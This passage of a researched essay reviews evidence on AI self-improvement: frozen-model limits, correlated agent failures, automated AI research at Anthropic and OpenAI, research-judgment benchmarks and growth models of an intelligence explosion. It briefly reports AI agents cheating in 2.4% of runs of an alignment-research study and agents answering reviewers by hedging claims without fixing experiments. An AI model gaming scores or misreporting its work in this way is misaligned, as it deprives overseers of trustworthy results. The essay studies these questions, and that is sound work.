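Every self-editing agent described here kept its weights frozen during the search, so the second step seems to apply to all of them. That step must be right in one sense, because a better code editor won't enable a model to solve a problem it can't understand under any circumstances.

But nobody knows where V*(W) is, and plateaus have been poor evidence of it. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, plateaued while writing kernels, then improved further after a supervisor agent reorganized the work. An agent could also write a program that trains a second model, then use that model as a tool. The agent's own weights would still be frozen, but V*(W) would no longer limit it much. Zhang, Hu and colleagues mention retraining as a possible extension of their method but did not try it because of the cost.

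In practice, people also replace the model. When Liu and colleagues put DeepSeek-V4-Pro into the scaffold that had evolved with the small Qwen model, the combined system solved 96.9% of the full Polyglot benchmark. The ceiling set by a frozen model therefore limits one run of one system, and it moves whenever someone switches to a better model.

To see whether gains shrink in real work, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave two Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 bugs. For Sonnet, the stronger model, the average improvement over the best earlier attempt was 0.156 in the second round, 0.068 in the third and 0.029 in the fourth. The gains shrank as predicted, but they would have shrunk anyway because easy tasks drop out once an agent solves them, leaving less to gain in later rounds. The researchers also looked at 401 sessions in which programmers worked with AI, and found that the amount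 of code changed usually fell from one saved version to the next. It fell in much the same way in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed. People also make their big changes first and polish afterwards, so this pattern isn't evidence of a limit specific to frozen models.

### Agents that fail together

One way to try to get past a single agent's limits is to run several. If someone picks the best answer each time, the group can do no better on a given task than its best member could, though it may reach that result sooner. A majority vote can beat every member across many tasks, but, as in the leap-year example, only if the members make different mistakes.

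Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues checked this with 30 sets of attempts at the 55 bugs, using the two Claude models and three ways of giving feedback. A majority failed on 23 of the 55 bugs (42%), so a vote would have failed on those too. The average agent failed on 36%. If the agents had failed independently at that rate, at least half of the agents would have failed together on only about four bugs.

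They did not all share the same blind spots, however. Half of the 30 used the weaker model, Haiku 4.5, which failed more than half the tasks, so many of the 23 were probably too hard for Haiku. Some bugs are also harder for everyone, so failures overlap even among unrelated programmers. The researchers used only one company's models and did not test whether agents built on models from different companies would fail on different tasks.

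Shared failures matter less when tests can reliably identify a correct fix, because one success in 30 attempts is then enough, without a vote. Shared failures matter more when an agent judges its own edits, since copies of the same model may miss the same fault both when they write the code and when they review it.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues designed, but did not run, a more direct test of the idea of a frozen-model ceiling. It would give one model four scaffolds in turn: no tools, the ability to run tests, the ability to search code, and the ability to write and keep its own tools. Every agent would complete every round on the same tasks, even after a success. The main measure would be pass@k. If it levels off at a higher value with each better scaffold, scaffolds extend what a frozen model can do. If it levels off at the same value, they only help the model reach the same solutions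 sooner.

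## Automating the research that builds the next model

An agent that rewrites its own scaffold still depends on a model somebody else trained. In the widest improvement loop, AI systems write the code and run the experiments that produce the next model, which then does the same work better. AI companies call this *recursive self-improvement*. They have automated much of this work, but people still decide what to work on.

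### Who sets the goals and judges the results

Suppose a company wants its next model to make fewer mistakes in long programs. Somebody decides the problem deserves computing time and designs a change to the training, such as more practice on large repositories. Programmers write the code and prepare the data. Small trial runs show whether the change helps, provided somebody notices when a run crashes or a score rises for the wrong reason. The change goes into the large training run only if the results convince the people in charge.

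AI can help with this work, do assigned parts of it, or run all of it:

| Role of AI | Who sets the goal | Who does the work | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | People | People, with AI | People |
| Doing assigned parts | People | AI | People, often with automatic scores |
| Running all of it | AI | AI | AI, perhaps under human supervision |

The leading companies now assign parts of this research to AI. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028. Its staff still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. High-level planning made up very little of the text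 its agents produced. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied their output by about four. Anthropic thinks both multiples overstate the gain.

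The 80% figure measures only who wrote the code. An engineer who chose the task, described it and reviewed the result may have done the harder part.

OpenAI counts completed tasks instead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The results depend heavily on the kind of work. The table includes two figures from the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), those for technical questions and for training environments:

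| Work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and those choices may have changed as the models improved. The figures understate the progress if researchers now hand over harder tasks, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks to keep for themselves. The figures also count a routine check the same as a task that was holding up a whole project. A failed attempt can also create extra work for people. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

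The ideas still come mostly from people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers who worked on the initial training developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

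### From eight times the code to faster research

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much research output might grow if researchers produced eight times as much code. If they spend a share *s* of their time on code, produce M times as much of it, and do everything else at the old rate, their total output grows by a factor of M^*s* under a standard economic model. If they spend half their time on code, eight times as much code increases total output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

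AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for this with a middle value lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. People also write code they would never have bothered with before, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa settles on a central estimate of 2.5, though he notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

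Making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up improvement in the company's models by less than 2.8 times, because experiments also need chips. Kwa uses a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is (research labor)^0.55 × (computing)^0.45. With the same chips, 2.8 times the labor gives about 1.8 times the pace. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall rate of progress.

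Gains shrink in a similar way in ordinary software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. AI tools, including autonomous agents, led to 180% more saved code changes, but only 50% more projects and about 30% more releases.

### Research with a score to improve

Agents do very well at research when somebody has already defined success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier results, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before testing. Another model checked the code, and training then ran for about 30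 minutes on one GPU. Separate software scored the result and rejected any method that damaged the trained model's general abilities.

For all ten faults, the top method also worked on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 people, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours each. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after about six hours. For deception, the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the people achieved 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

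The contest was unequal because the people each proposed an idea and could not revise it after seeing the result, whereas the agents tried more than 150 methods on most of the faults. But giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, so human guidance on method seems to have added little. People had chosen the faults and the tests, though, and the researchers had to exclude 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating.

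With enough attempts, an agent can succeed without choosing its experiments well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested that choice separately by having the model design experiments and interpret the results while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two attempting each of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt.

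Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person's. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so the models have mostly become faster at reaching good results.

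Claude did worse when it had to work out what counted as success. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data for checking progress. The efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54 times, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The second figure also compares Claude working without the score to experts who had it, which puts Claude at a disadvantage. The researchers classified 540 model submissions and found no wholly new component in any of them. The experts' submissions had none either, so this doesn't show that people are more inventive.

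### Research without a score

In open-ended research, somebody has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One asked how to control a language model's personality, and the other how a model for tabular data could detect when new data differ from its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its use of AI models and additional money for GPUs. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded Claude's.

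They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing failing machines, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped promising hypotheses after small tests on poor data. The agent working on the personality question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Each agent spent less than half of its model budget.

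The agents also had automatic reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later found. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a paper. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they should have changed the experiments. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. The rejections therefore don't show that AI can already judge research well enough to train better researchers.

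The graders may have been harsher because they knew that AI had written the papers and because they had spent months on their own solutions. Two papers are also a very small sample. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain the result. But companies have since released stronger models.

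*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgment on its own by having models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give about 50%, and a model's score could easily be off by ten points. The experienced researchers' estimated agreement with each other was only 53% before they discussed the proposals in pairs, and the test uses only pairs on which they were confident and the scores were far apart.

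*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, written from research published up to 2025, with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the topics that people went on to study, but rarely the specific approaches. In blind reviews, experts marked the AI proposals down most for their chances of success.

Anthropic tested Claude on smaller decisions, using real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A model that was shown how each session ended rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggested next step above the human's in 64% of 129 cases, compared with 51% for suggestions from a model five months older. When the human had chosen well, it rated Claude's suggestion higher only about 20% of the time. Claude might therefore give a useful second opinion when a researcher is stuck but be a poor replacement for one who is doing well.

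### Does each improvement speed up the next?

Suppose AI could do all of this research on a fixed number of chips. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, which would improve the software further. Whether this loop accelerates depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency doubles when the same work takes half the computation.

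To double efficiency, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But there are now twice as many AI researchers, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. For r = 0.7 this factor is about 1.35, and for r = 1.2 it is about 0.89. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take:

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1.2 |
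|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 8.1 months | 5.3 months |
| 5th | 20 months | 3.8 months |
| 10th | 87 months | 2.1 months |
| All ten together | 27 years | 3.1 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1, each would take six months. At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 55 months, which is impossible, so something outside the model would have to stop the acceleration before then. At r = 0.7, progress would slow but never stop.

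Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* starts from a standard growth equation:

(1/A) dA/dt = θA^(−β)E^λ

A is efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The higher β is, the faster improvements get harder to find. λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. If AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate increases over time if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. The table assumes that λ is 1. A lower λ would make both the acceleration and the slowdown more gradual.

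### How uncertain r is

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research organization Forethought, puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it would take 61% as long. Forethought gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first. It also expects progress to jump to between 2 and 32 times its 2020–2024 pace when AI takes over all the research, so even if r were below 1, progress would slow from a faster starting pace.

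The range is wide because the evidence is poor. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates measure the efficiency of training a model but not of running it afterward. They also come from years when companies bought far more chips, so some of the apparent progress in software may have come from increased computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. With a fixed number of chips, researchers might find fewer improvements of this kind.

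Better data also make the measurements harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may have come from better training data rather than new algorithms, and notes that changing some assumptions could alter estimates nearly tenfold. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes much of the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. All these estimates are also based on research done by people, so they may not apply to research done by AI.

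### Computation, time and judgment

More AI researchers may be of little use if they are all waiting for chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data from four AI companies for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labor can replace computing. Labor replaced computing easily in one model, but hardly at all in another that accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, which lies between these extremes, a hundred times as much labor on the same chips would make progress about 13 times as fast.

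AI researchers could also use their chips better, by learning more from small experiments or reducing the compute each experiment needs. Claude's result on *TasteVal* is a modest example, because choosing experiments 2.3 times as efficiently has the same effect as running the same series on chips 2.3 times as fast. But those tasks needed only one GPU, and an idea that works at that scale may fail in a training run thousands of times as large.

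Time is a separate constraint. A larger cluster can run more experiments at once, but researchers often need the result of one before they can design the next. If each doubling required a new main training run, and that run took three months, the two-month doublings in the table would be impossible. Some improvements, such as a better scaffold or faster kernels, don't require a new run, and more efficient training can shorten the run itself. AlphaEvolve's kernel for training Gemini shortened training time by only 1%.

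Judgment limits progress as essential work did in Brooks's argument. By his formula, research could become at most 20 times as fast if people still had to do 5% of the work, and at most 3.3 times as fast if they had to do 30%. Anthropic estimates that setting directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the work, but it has found that human code review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown.

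### The case for acceleration and the case for a slowdown

*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some observers expect AI research to become fully automated and accelerate rapidly, while others see the use of AI in research as an extension of ordinary software.

Anthropic expects AI research to accelerate. It argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer are years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude does well. Even if Claude never acquired good research judgment, each person could direct far more work. The company also suspects that models will eventually acquire this judgment, as they have other abilities they once lacked. *TasteVal* gives this some support. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecast, the chance that better judgment alone would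 lead to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because their tasks are small and easy to score.

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team that gave agents the two unpublished questions doubt that improving measurable scores will lead to explosive progress. They expect companies to discover new bottlenecks as they remove the known ones, and cite the supply of energy for data centers as one that few people anticipated. They acknowledge that they are known for this position and that it could influence their research.

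The two sides agree that AI can speed up work on efficiency, which is easy to measure and is what r describes. They disagree about how much else would follow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a growth model to separate two effects. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the research tasks that AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Research needs both kinds of task, so efficiency gains alone would leave a growing number of AI systems idle while people finished their tasks. The case for sustained acceleration therefore also depends on models improving at judgment, and there is still little evidence of that outside tasks with a clear score.

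If automation were already greatly speeding up progress, new models should be improving much faster than before. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index of model ability, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. The first rate is about 17% higher, which may be partly due to the different versions of the index or to additional chips. But most of the increase in automation is recent. OpenAI's agents worked 11 times as long per researcher in October as in May, so much of their work may not yet have reached a released model.
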